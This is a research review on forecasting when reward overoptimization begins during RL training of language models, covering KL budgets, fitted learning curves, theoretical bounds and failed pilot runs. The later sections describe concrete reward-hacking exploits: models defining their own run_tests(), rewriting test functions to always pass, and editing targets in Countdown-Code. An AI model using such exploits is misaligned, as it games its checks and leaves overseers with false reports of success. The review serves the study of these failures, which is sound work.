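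The maximum-entropy runs are also evidence against assuming that a KL distance that is safe for one model is safe for another. A 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at KL distances similar to those that smaller and larger models reached without immediate collapse. If the peak comes at the same distance for a small and a large policy, as it nearly did for the two sizes that Gao and colleagues compared, a forecaster could use the small policy as a pilot for the large one after correcting for the difference in speed. If the larger policy in the invented example moved at 80% of the pilot's speed (in d per step), its peak would come at step 280.

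A KL penalty can change the question from when the run will pass the gold peak to whether it will. Suppose the penalty makes KL distance level off at 15 nats. If β is 0.20, the gold peak is at 20 nats, so the run never reaches it and never overoptimizes. If β is 0.22, the peak is at 13 nats, so the run passes it and levels off at a lower gold reward. The forecast depends on telling these two curves apart from pilot data at 4 nats, where they differ by less than 0.03.

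### Why best-of-n makes a poor pilot for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does not overoptimize at the same KL distance as best-of-n, because its KL distance increases far more for the same gain in reward. This limits the use of best-of-n as a pilot, which is otherwise attractive because it needs no training. A developer could sample many answers from the initial model and find the n at which gold reward peaks. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the initial policy already gives, so its KL distance grows slowly. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step, and some of the changes increase KL distance without raising proxy or gold reward.

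Reinforcement learning and best-of-n still differ when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but then peaked at a higher gold reward. A best-of-n pilot would therefore underestimate the trained model's peak gold reward, at least in their setting.

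### Exploits that need little KL distance

All of these forecasts assume that a policy must travel a certain distance before it can do much damage to gold reward. A short calculation shows how a small, well-aimed change can break that assumption. Suppose that the initial policy uses an exploit with probability p, and training raises this to q while leaving everything else in proportion. The KL distance is then

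KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the smallest distance that can produce this change. If the baseline rate p is one in a thousand, a hack rate of 5% costs only 0.15 nats and a hack rate of one half costs 2.8. Even a policy that always uses the exploit needs only 6.9 nats. If the exploit works on just a tenth of the prompts, we can divide all these figures by ten, since KL distance is an average over prompts.

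Harmless changes can add far more KL distance. The KL distance of a whole answer is the sum of the expected contributions of its tokens, the short pieces of text the model writes one at a time. A slight change of phrasing that adds 0.01 nats per token adds 10 nats over an answer of 1,000 tokens, perhaps without affecting either reward.

A run at 3 nats may be exploiting its reward on half its answers, even though another run at 10 nats may have changed only its writing style. In the invented example, 2.8 nats falls within the pilot, well before the 20-nat peak that the law predicts. The laws work when the proxy's errors are spread over many answers and the policy drifts into them gradually. They have no term for one specific exploit, and a pilot that has never sampled the exploit provides no data for adding one.

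### Extrapolating learning curves

Gold labels are expensive, so most recent work on forecasting reinforcement learning extrapolates scores that a program can compute. The largest test comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train models on mathematics problems. They fitted the curve

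R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. For their longest run, on an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted the next 50,000. The measured pass rate followed the prediction closely. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015, and they adopted 0.02 as their margin of error.

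The choice of formula mattered here too. The actual curve leveled off near 0.65. The sigmoid had predicted a ceiling of 0.645, while a power law, the usual choice for forecasting pretraining, predicted 1.0 from the same data. When Khatri and colleagues left out more of the early data, the power law's prediction dropped to 0.74 and the sigmoid's stayed the same.

This is good evidence for predicting proxy reward, but not for predicting gold reward. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from training, using automated answer checkers like those that supplied the training reward, so in effect they predicted proxy reward on new prompts. A model that learned to fool the checker would also raise this pass rate. The fitted curve also only rises toward its ceiling, so no values of its constants could predict a gold peak followed by a decline.

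The 8-billion-parameter run was also far along its curve where the fitted data ended. With the published constants (C_mid about 10,900 GPU-hours and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the next 50,000 added less than another 5%. The forecast wasn't trivial, since the power law failed on the same data, but the run had almost reached the plateau that the fit located. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mostly with runs that, like a short pilot, covered only the early part of the curve, so they replaced the sigmoid with a local approximation that has no ceiling to estimate.

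Khatri and colleagues also say that their main goal was to find recipes that scale predictably, rather than to predict how an arbitrary recipe would scale. Several recipes failed along the way. Their first baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a GRPO recipe did so after about 6,000, as more answers hit the length limit and were cut off. When 10% to 15% of answers were cut off, performance typically dropped and didn't recover. They recommend monitoring this share as a warning sign, which suggests that the pass-rate curve alone doesn't give enough warning. With smaller batches, scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out training problems continued to climb. This divergence is the most relevant result for gold reward, and the fitted curve can't show it.

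Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested something closer to gold reward, because they extrapolated scores on benchmarks from outside the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO in two runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted two formulas up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. One formula was the sigmoid, and the other was a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which never levels off. Both fit the first 200 steps almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable over that range. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened on several benchmarks and on the average, as the sigmoid predicted. Predictions held up well on mathematics but were much less reliable on coding and planning.

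Cheng and colleagues suggest why two different formulas can fit so well. In a simplified setting where training only shifts probability among reasoning strategies the model already has, both formulas closely approximate the true curve over a limited range. A close fit to a pilot run is therefore weak evidence that either formula holds beyond the pilot's range, as with the three gold-reward formulas above. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) objects more broadly that earlier work often did not check the predictions of its fitted laws, and argues from its own fits that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments.

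In *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) studied four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that training reward rises slowly, then quickly, then saturates. They fitted a formula that forecasts when the plateau will begin, so that developers can stop there and save compute. This is reasonable if the reward is sound, but otherwise the plateau may be too late to stop, as in the medical run of Yang and colleagues, where gold reward peaked while the proxy score was still rising.

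*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and derives the shape of the reward curve from the GRPO update itself. Its equation describes average reward as a damped oscillator, which settles toward a fixed level like a weight on a spring in oil. The equation fits the training reward of three models with an R² of at least 0.91, meaning it accounts for at least 91% of the variation. But the paper states that a reward curve alone cannot distinguish reward hacking from several other failures, such as an unstable optimizer or a policy that has collapsed onto a few answers. To tell these apart, it also compares training reward with evaluation scores, which requires measuring something other than the proxy.

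Ghosh and colleagues tried two group sizes (the number of answers sampled per prompt) and found that the average reward curve was nearly the same for both. A pilot with small groups could therefore forecast the proxy reward of a full run with larger ones, using less compute. But when Deng and colleagues changed the group size, the onset of exploitation moved markedly, so a pilot that matches the full run's reward curve may still start to exploit its reward at a different step.

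## Can theory say in advance how far optimization may go?

Fitting a curve to a pilot run requires gold labels, and the forecast depends on a formula that may not hold beyond the pilot. A developer could instead try to calculate, before training starts, how much KL distance the proxy can support, and cap the run at that KL budget. Aouad and colleagues derive such a budget from the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. Other theorists start from the size of the proxy's error, or from how often it makes extreme errors. A developer would need the inputs to all of these calculations before the run, and most of those inputs are hard to get.

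### A budget set by the preference data

Aouad and colleagues reduce training to choosing from a list. The list holds every possible answer, and each answer's gold reward comes independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. All information about the rewards comes from M comparisons, each of which records which of two answers has the higher gold reward. The initial policy picks a suitable answer blindly, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy can use the comparisons in any way, as long as its KL distance from the initial policy stays within a budget K. Its average gain in gold reward over the initial policy then satisfies

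gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

While K is the smaller of the two terms, the ceiling rises in proportion to √K, which matches the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Once K passes the logarithm, extra KL distance no longer raises the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more usable information. The practical advice is to set K at roughly ln(pM).

If p = 1, meaning that every answer on the list suits every prompt, the useful budget is ln 1,000 ≈ 7 nats with 1,000 comparisons and about 14 nats with 1,000,000. Doubling the budget in this way raises the ceiling on the gain from 3.7σ to 5.3σ. Each tenfold drop in p, which means less overlap between prompts, lowers the budget by 2.3 nats. At p = 0.01, the same two datasets support about 2 and 9 nats.

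### Why the ceiling holds

The two terms come from separate arguments. The argument about KL distance uses a standard inequality from information theory: the average of any quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL distance from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Take f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen answer and t is any positive number. The initial policy picks blindly, so R is normal under it and the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). Dividing the inequality by t gives

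gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, so we can pick the t that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is √(2K)/σ. The bound becomes σ√(2K).

The argument about data starts by counting. M comparisons mention at most 2M different answers, and any other answer has an expected reward of μ whatever the comparisons show. All of the gain must therefore come from answers that appear in the comparisons and also suit the prompt, and there are at most 2pM of these on average. No policy can beat one that always picks the best of them. Let Z be the amount by which that best answer exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the candidates, its average is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

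gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

which is the earlier bound with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K. The best t now gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both arguments still work when the annotator sometimes prefers the worse answer.

To show that a policy can come close to this ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to rank about √(2M) answers completely, comparing every pair. A policy that picks high-ranked answers then gains about σ√(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) when K and p√(2M) are both large. The square root halves the logarithm, so the two formulas differ by a factor of about √2 in the gain and about 2 in the budget. With p = 1, the ceiling stops rising at 7.6 nats for 1,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million, while the gain from this construction stops rising at 3.8 and 7.3. So even if the model were exactly right, a developer would know the budget only to within a factor of two.

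### What the experiments tested

Aouad and colleagues ran a best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them into 300,000 comparisons, and trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 of those comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts they drew 8,192 answers, tried n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried reweighting, which weights each sampled answer exponentially by its proxy reward to approximate the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

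They fitted the peak gains with a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. The table gives the R² of each fit in four of their ten settings.

| Proxy size, labels and method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
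| 4 billion, exact labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth proportional to M or √M clearly does not fit. The case for √(ln M) over ln M is much weaker. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, ln M fits the smallest proxy slightly better. Statistical tests could not separate the two forms for that proxy with either kind of label, but they favored √(ln M) for the larger proxies with exact labels. The fits for noisy labels are also between 94.7% and 96.3%, below the 97% to 99% reported in the paper's abstract. The two forms are hard to tell apart because ln M only about doubles over the whole experiment, from 6.4 to 12.6. Over that range, a straight line in ln M differs from √(ln M) by at most about 4% of that curve's total rise.

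These fits describe the height of the gold peak, but a developer choosing a budget needs to know where the peak occurs. The largest n in the experiment corresponds to about 8 nats. With p = 1, the recommended budget passes 8 nats at around 3,000 comparisons, so for most of the larger datasets the experiment did not reach the recommended budget.

A further difficulty is choosing a value for p. A developer knows M exactly and can estimate σ by scoring some of the initial policy's answers with the gold measure, but Aouad and colleagues describe p only as a stylized measure of overlap between prompts and give no way to measure it. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, so if we took the list of answers literally, the comparisons would contain no information about the test answers and the gain would be zero. The proxies did produce gains because reward models generalize from the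 answers they have seen to similar ones, and the theory represents that ability only through p.

The assumption that gold scores are normally distributed matters less, since the fits were good even though scores on four sampled prompts were visibly skewed. The formula has no term for the size of the proxy, which Gao and colleagues found had the clearest effect on the peak, so it is best read as a limit for a proxy that uses its data perfectly. Neither the experiments nor the fits involve training a policy, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so a run that stopped at ln(pM) nats might stop well before its gold peak.

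The bound also doesn't predict a decline in gold reward. In the proof that a policy can approach the ceiling, the proxy reward of an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average proxy reward and average gold reward are then equal, so optimizing harder can make gold reward level off but can't lower it. A decline requires a proxy that overrates some answers, and the theoretical model doesn't include such errors.

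When optimization only selects among a model's answers, a developer with gold labels can calculate directly where gold reward peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes an algorithm, HedgeTune, that needs one sample of the initial policy's answers, scored on both proxy and gold reward. If u is the fraction of answers that an answer beats on proxy reward, best-of-n multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The developer can use this formula to calculate the average gold reward for every n from the same sample. At n = 1,000, though, nearly all the weight falls on the top 1% of answers, so most of the labels should go there. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a softer version that chooses randomly among the n answers, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. If the proxy has errors, the best strength of that preference is finite,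 but it depends on how large the errors are.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use a similar model and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Rewards in their model depend only on outcomes, and each outcome's gold reward is independent of the others. The agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes proxy reward with no KL limit. An agent that knows nothing does little good or harm, while an agent that expertly maximizes an arbitrary reward does much worse. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold V between these two levels of gold reward and call anything below it catastrophic. To keep the agent above V, the proxy must contain at least

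D(V, v) / p_att

bits of information about the gold reward. Here p_att is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. The number v is slightly above the average gold reward from maximizing an arbitrary reward, and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities V and v.

With invented values of V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p_att is one in a million, the proxy needs 2.3 million bits. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, so this requires at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues think the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, 2pM must similarly reach about 1 before the comparisons support a KL budget of even one nat.

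The argument depends on how far a reward model can generalize. If outcomes fall into groups with the same gold reward, p_att becomes the chance of reaching the easiest group. If an agent could reach that group half the time, the requirement in the example would drop to under 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to help this much, but this relies on assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption makes a large group as hard to reach as a single outcome, when it would usually be easier.

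They also prove that limited optimization can be useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the developer supplies about the gold reward, optimizing some proxy at some strength under a KL penalty beats the best uninformed policy, provided that the equally good uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they actually do. The proof shows that a suitable strength exists but does not calculate it. The quantities p_att and v are no easier to obtain, because they are averages over all the environments and preferences that the developer considers possible, and nobody has a procedure for measuring them before a run.

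### When a KL limit gives no protection

A KL budget is useful only if a policy must move some distance from its starting point before the proxy's errors dominate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition fails when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such answers one time in a thousand, and is otherwise unchanged, raises average proxy reward by more than 1 with a KL distance of only about 0.013 nats. A policy that produces answers scoring above a million, one time in a million, achieves the same increase with a KL distance below 0.00003 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), both policies would have a KL distance of about 1 nat.

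With heavy-tailed errors, any KL limit, however small, allows policies with enormous proxy reward and about the same gold reward as the initial policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization barely changes gold reward. They prove only that such policies exist, and they expect that whether a run finds one depends on the training dynamics.

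They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper limit, average gold reward rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed a peak and then a decline in gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that real errors depend on gold reward. In their example, gold reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy equals gold reward except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, whose scores carry random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest proxy scores then go to middling answers. They state that average gold reward tends to 0 as selection gets stricter. With these numbers it should tend to 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, but either way it stops improving.

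A developer can check the proxy's tail before a run, without any gold labels, by scoring many answers from the initial model. Kwa and colleagues did this for Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using 16,000 answers from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for high-scoring text and didn't find an exploit that needed little KL distance. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would take about 13 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. But 16,000 samples are too few to rule out a high-scoring answer that occurs one time in a billion, and a proxy can have a light tail whether or not its errors depend on gold reward. The result also doesn't apply to a bounded proxy, such as the share of tests passed, though exploits of such proxies can need little KL distance too.

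El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then allowed the error to depend on gold reward. If gold reward and the error are normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, strong optimization raises gold reward by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each unit of proxy reward. This ratio is the same at every level of selection, so normal errors can't make gold reward rise and then fall, even when they depend on it.

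In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to accompany low gold reward, and optimization drives average gold reward to its minimum. The average falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so knowing how heavy the tail is wouldn't tell a developer how quickly gold reward will fall. They acknowledge that nobody has access to either the goal or the error in real settings.

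### Stopping from a bound on the proxy's error

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that needs one number about the proxy. They studied small problems with finitely many states and actions, and described a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of frequencies. The proxy's error is the angle θ between its direction and the gold reward's, after removing differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies.

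The frequencies that a policy can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Optimization starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises gold reward as long as θ, the angle between the proxy and gold directions, is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along it, which turns its path away from the proxy's direction, and later faces turn it further. Gold reward begins to fall once the path is more than 90 degrees from the gold direction.

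If the path currently makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, and the gold direction is within θ of the proxy's, then the gold direction could be up to φ + θ away from the path. Gold reward might therefore be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ drops below sin θ. The developer can calculate cos φ from the proxy alone, by dividing the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement by its largest possible value. The rule is to stop when this ratio falls below 34% if θ is 20 degrees, or below 71% if θ is 45 degrees.

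Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grid worlds, trees and random problems with up to 512 states. Without early stopping, gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. It lost this much because it stops early enough to be safe for every gold reward within θ of the proxy, and most of those would have kept rising.

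The rule is applied during a run and doesn't identify a step in advance. A forecaster could avoid fitting gold reward by extrapolating the proxy's rate of improvement from a pilot run to the step where that rate crosses the threshold. But for a language model, the states would be all possible partial answers, and estimating from samples how often a policy visits them would take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

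The developer also needs θ before the run. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the method and amount of data behind the proxy, or directly from a costly measure of gold reward such as expert judgment. An overestimate only makes the run stop too early, but an underestimate removes the guarantee, and gold reward may fall as far as it would without the rule. An underestimate is likely when an exploit is rare, because a sample of labeled answers that misses it will make the proxy look more accurate than it is.

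## Where have forecasts from short or small runs failed?

No published study appears to have fitted an overoptimization law to a shortened run, forecast the step at which gold reward would start to fall, and then continued the run to check. Gao et al. tested how far their formulas extrapolate but did not forecast a step. Raychev et al. fitted the effect of model size after the fact, used the same gold judge to choose checkpoints and to score them, and did not estimate how much repeated runs would differ. Deng et al. and Beigi et al. did compare forecasts of onset with real runs, but they made those forecasts with a simulator and with probes of partly trained models, not with a curve fitted to gold reward.

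The evidence of failure comes from experiments that had other aims. In some, researchers did both a short or small pilot run and the full run it might have replaced, and the two disagreed, so the pilot would have misled a forecaster. In others, researchers did only the full run, and we have to infer from its early steps what a pilot would have shown. None of these experiments shows how far off a particular fitted curve would have been.

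### Small policies that gave little warning

The main early evidence comes from small neural networks, not language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies in four simulated environments to drive some of the cars on a highway, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or give insulin to a patient with diabetes. They wrote a gold reward for each environment, then made nine proxies in total by changing the weights of the reward's parts, replacing one measure with another, or measuring only part of the scene.

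They then varied what they call optimization power, mostly by changing the network's parameter count by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As checks on the main result, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the policy's actions and the quality of its observations, each in one environment. The counts below refer to network size.

| Environment | Gold reward | Proxies | Gold reward fell in larger networks | Fell abruptly |
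|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | Health, economic and political costs | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement in one version | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment to the patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one of the abrupt cases, policies controlled cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The gold reward was based on commute time, and the proxy used average speed instead. Smaller policies merged their car, which slowed traffic on the main road slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The many cars on the main road no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived and the average commute became much longer.

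Someone who had trained only the smaller networks would have seen a policy that merged. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not catch every case of reward hacking. They did not fit a trend to the small networks and measure its error on the large ones, so their experiments show the jump but not how wrong a forecast would have been. Gao and colleagues later found that policy size hardly moved the peak in gold reward, but their two policies differed in size only by a factor of five, and their proxy was a learned reward model rather than a formula with one loophole that raised reward.

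Four of the nine flawed proxies caused no fall in gold reward at any network size tested, so expecting a fall from every flawed proxy would also have been wrong.

Pan and colleagues' test of training steps is the closest to a short pilot. They used Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Proxy and gold reward rose together at first, and then gold reward fell as training continued. The same kind of proxy did no harm in Riverraid as networks grew. A developer who compared small networks with larger ones could therefore have approved it, and longer training would then have lowered gold reward. Since Pan and colleagues varied training steps only in this environment, we don't know how often tests of network size and training length disagree.

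They also measured the correlation between proxy and gold reward across 30 trial episodes, which a developer could easily do in a pilot. They measured it for a policy from the first 1% of training and for the policy that scored highest on the proxy. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still clearly positive, and gold reward fell anyway. It was negative only for the merging task with average speed as the proxy. A strong early correlation was therefore poor evidence that a proxy would stay safe, although the most strongly correlated pairs did not produce reward hacking.

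Because the abrupt falls came with little warning, Pan and colleagues turned from forecasting to detection. Each detector compared an unknown policy with a trusted one, usually a small network that people had checked, and labeled the unknown policy acceptable or problematic without access to gold reward. To do this, it measured how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. Pan and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranked a random problematic policy above a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%.

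The detector that used average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL distance, scored 88.9% on a highway bottleneck and 45.2% on the epidemic. Another, which used the range of a different distance measure, scored 88.1% on the epidemic and 57.1% on one of the merging tasks. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and each task had only 10 to 23 policies. So distance from a trusted policy was an unreliable sign of exploitation here too, as it can be when an exploit needs little KL distance. These detectors also examine policies that already exist, so they can limit the damage after exploitation starts but can't forecast when it will start.

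### Clean early steps and a moving onset

The best-studied current example uses LeetCode programming puzzles. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), the scoring program runs that function. In Deng and colleagues' version, code that compiles earns a reward of 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the model's own tests earns another 3.

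Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, exploits this loophole or tries to in about 0.09% of its answers before training. In 200-step runs with 256 answers a step, exploits begin to outnumber correct answers after roughly 80 to 100 steps. By the end, the model exploits the loophole on about 79% of test problems. If the untrained rate persisted, a 50-step pilot would produce about a dozen exploits or attempts among its 12,800 answers, too few to estimate a growth rate and easy to overlook in a chart. This failure is inferred, because nobody stopped such a run at step 50 and published a forecast.

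Even a pilot identical to the full run can give a badly wrong estimate of the onset. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B ten times on each of eight recipes with this loophole. They repeatedly split each set of ten in half and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. The average error was 23.5%. For seven of the eight recipes, the error ranged from 8.8%, when the easiest problems came first, to 44.5%, when the problems on which the untrained model exploited the loophole most often came last.

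The error was exactly zero for the eighth recipe, which had the lowest learning rate, probably because none of its ten runs reached onset. For such runs, Deng and colleagues record the length of the run as the onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 27%. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, predicting from one pilot instead of five would raise the average error to about 40%. Five full runs of this model take about 245 GPU-hours, so a developer would use a lot of compute for a forecast with a wide margin of error.

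Sometimes the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, determines whether a model starts to exploit its reward at all. In three runs of the LeetCode environment, the training program reduced the reward for answers that a simulated detector with 90% accuracy flagged as exploits. One run ended with widespread exploitation and the other two did not. A developer who had tested the safeguard with only one run would have had a two-in-three chance of concluding that it worked.

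### An exploit that fades and returns

A pilot run can also give a misleading forecast even when it contains many exploit attempts. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used GRPO to train two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models had write access to the function that tested their code, but neither the prompt nor the reward included an instruction to use this access.

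For about the first ten steps, the models rewrote the test function in many of their answers, but most of these rewrites failed because the models wrote genuine checks that their own wrong solutions did not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that could not fail, and successful exploits soon dominated. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases with five random seeds for each model.

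A developer who stopped training at step 20 would have seen the share of answers that attempt an exploit fall for ten steps, and successful exploits stay rare throughout. A curve fitted to either quantity would have pointed toward an honest model, but the exploit took over five steps later. This failure is again inferred, and the setting is deliberately artificial. Wu and Tang say they granted write access to make exploitation easy to observe, and that real systems do not usually allow it.

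A pilot can also mislead when its problems are easier than those in the full run. In runs on easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never went back to exploiting its tests, but in runs on medium and hard problems the exploit returned. A pilot on the easier set would have made the training recipe look safe for the harder one. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer problems correctly and went back to exploiting its tests on both sets, so for that model the easier pilot would have correctly predicted the exploit's return on the harder set.

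Wu and Tang suspected that the difference came from how much reward the models could earn honestly. To test this, they limited the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10. Lower limits brought the exploit back sooner in both models. A pilot would therefore need to match the amount of reward the model can earn honestly in the full run, which depends on the model as well as the problems.

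The order of the prompts can change the supply of correct answers within a single run. One recipe that Deng and colleagues tested begins with the problems the initial model solves most often. Their pool has 992 problems and each step uses 16, so one pass takes 62 steps. A pilot that stopped halfway through the first pass would have trained only on the easier half. They found that exploitation took over earlier with this ordering than with many of the alternatives, and they suggest the reason may be that hard problems, where correct answers are scarce, are concentrated late in the pass.

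### Pilots that start from a different model

Developers often fine-tune a model on written examples before reinforcement learning. A pilot run may omit that stage or use an earlier version of the examples, and this difference can determine whether the model exploits its reward. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns one file with its expression and another with the test. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the gold reward depends on whether the expression solves the original problem. The model can earn the proxy reward by editing the numbers, the target or the test.

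Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the test, while the other six got better at the actual task. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating.

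After this stage, hack rates were near zero when reinforcement learning began, but most of the previously honest models started to exploit the test within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The 100-step figure is coarse because Khalifa and colleagues give no threshold for onset and plot smoothed curves.

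The researchers demonstrated this failure by running both versions. A complete run from the released Qwen2.5-7B model would have led to a forecast of no exploitation, but fewer than 200 cheating examples among 15,599 reversed the outcome. When the researchers removed those examples and repeated the process, hacking stayed near zero and the model's average gold reward settled at about 0.78. The hack rate at the start of reinforcement learning would not have distinguished the models that later exploited the test from those that hardly did. Deng and colleagues likewise found that the initial hack rate does not predict which runs start hacking earlier.

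The number of cheating examples would not have been enough to forecast reward hacking either. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Hacking began earlier with higher shares in all three of the small models they tried. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80% with every share, even 5%, which is only 100 cheating examples. The same model had stayed below 20% after fine-tuning on the larger set, which had nearly twice that many cheats among far more honest solutions. For this model, the share of cheats seems to have mattered more than the number, although the two experiments also differed in the amount of fine-tuning.

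In these results, small models were also poor predictors of larger ones. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B exploited the test and Qwen2.5-7B did not, so a forecast from the smaller model would have been a false alarm. After fine-tuning, exploitation stayed below 20% in Qwen3-4B but reached 80% to 90% in Qwen3-8B, so a forecast from the smaller model would have missed the onset. Size may not be the only cause, because Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models but trained only a small set of added weights in the larger ones.

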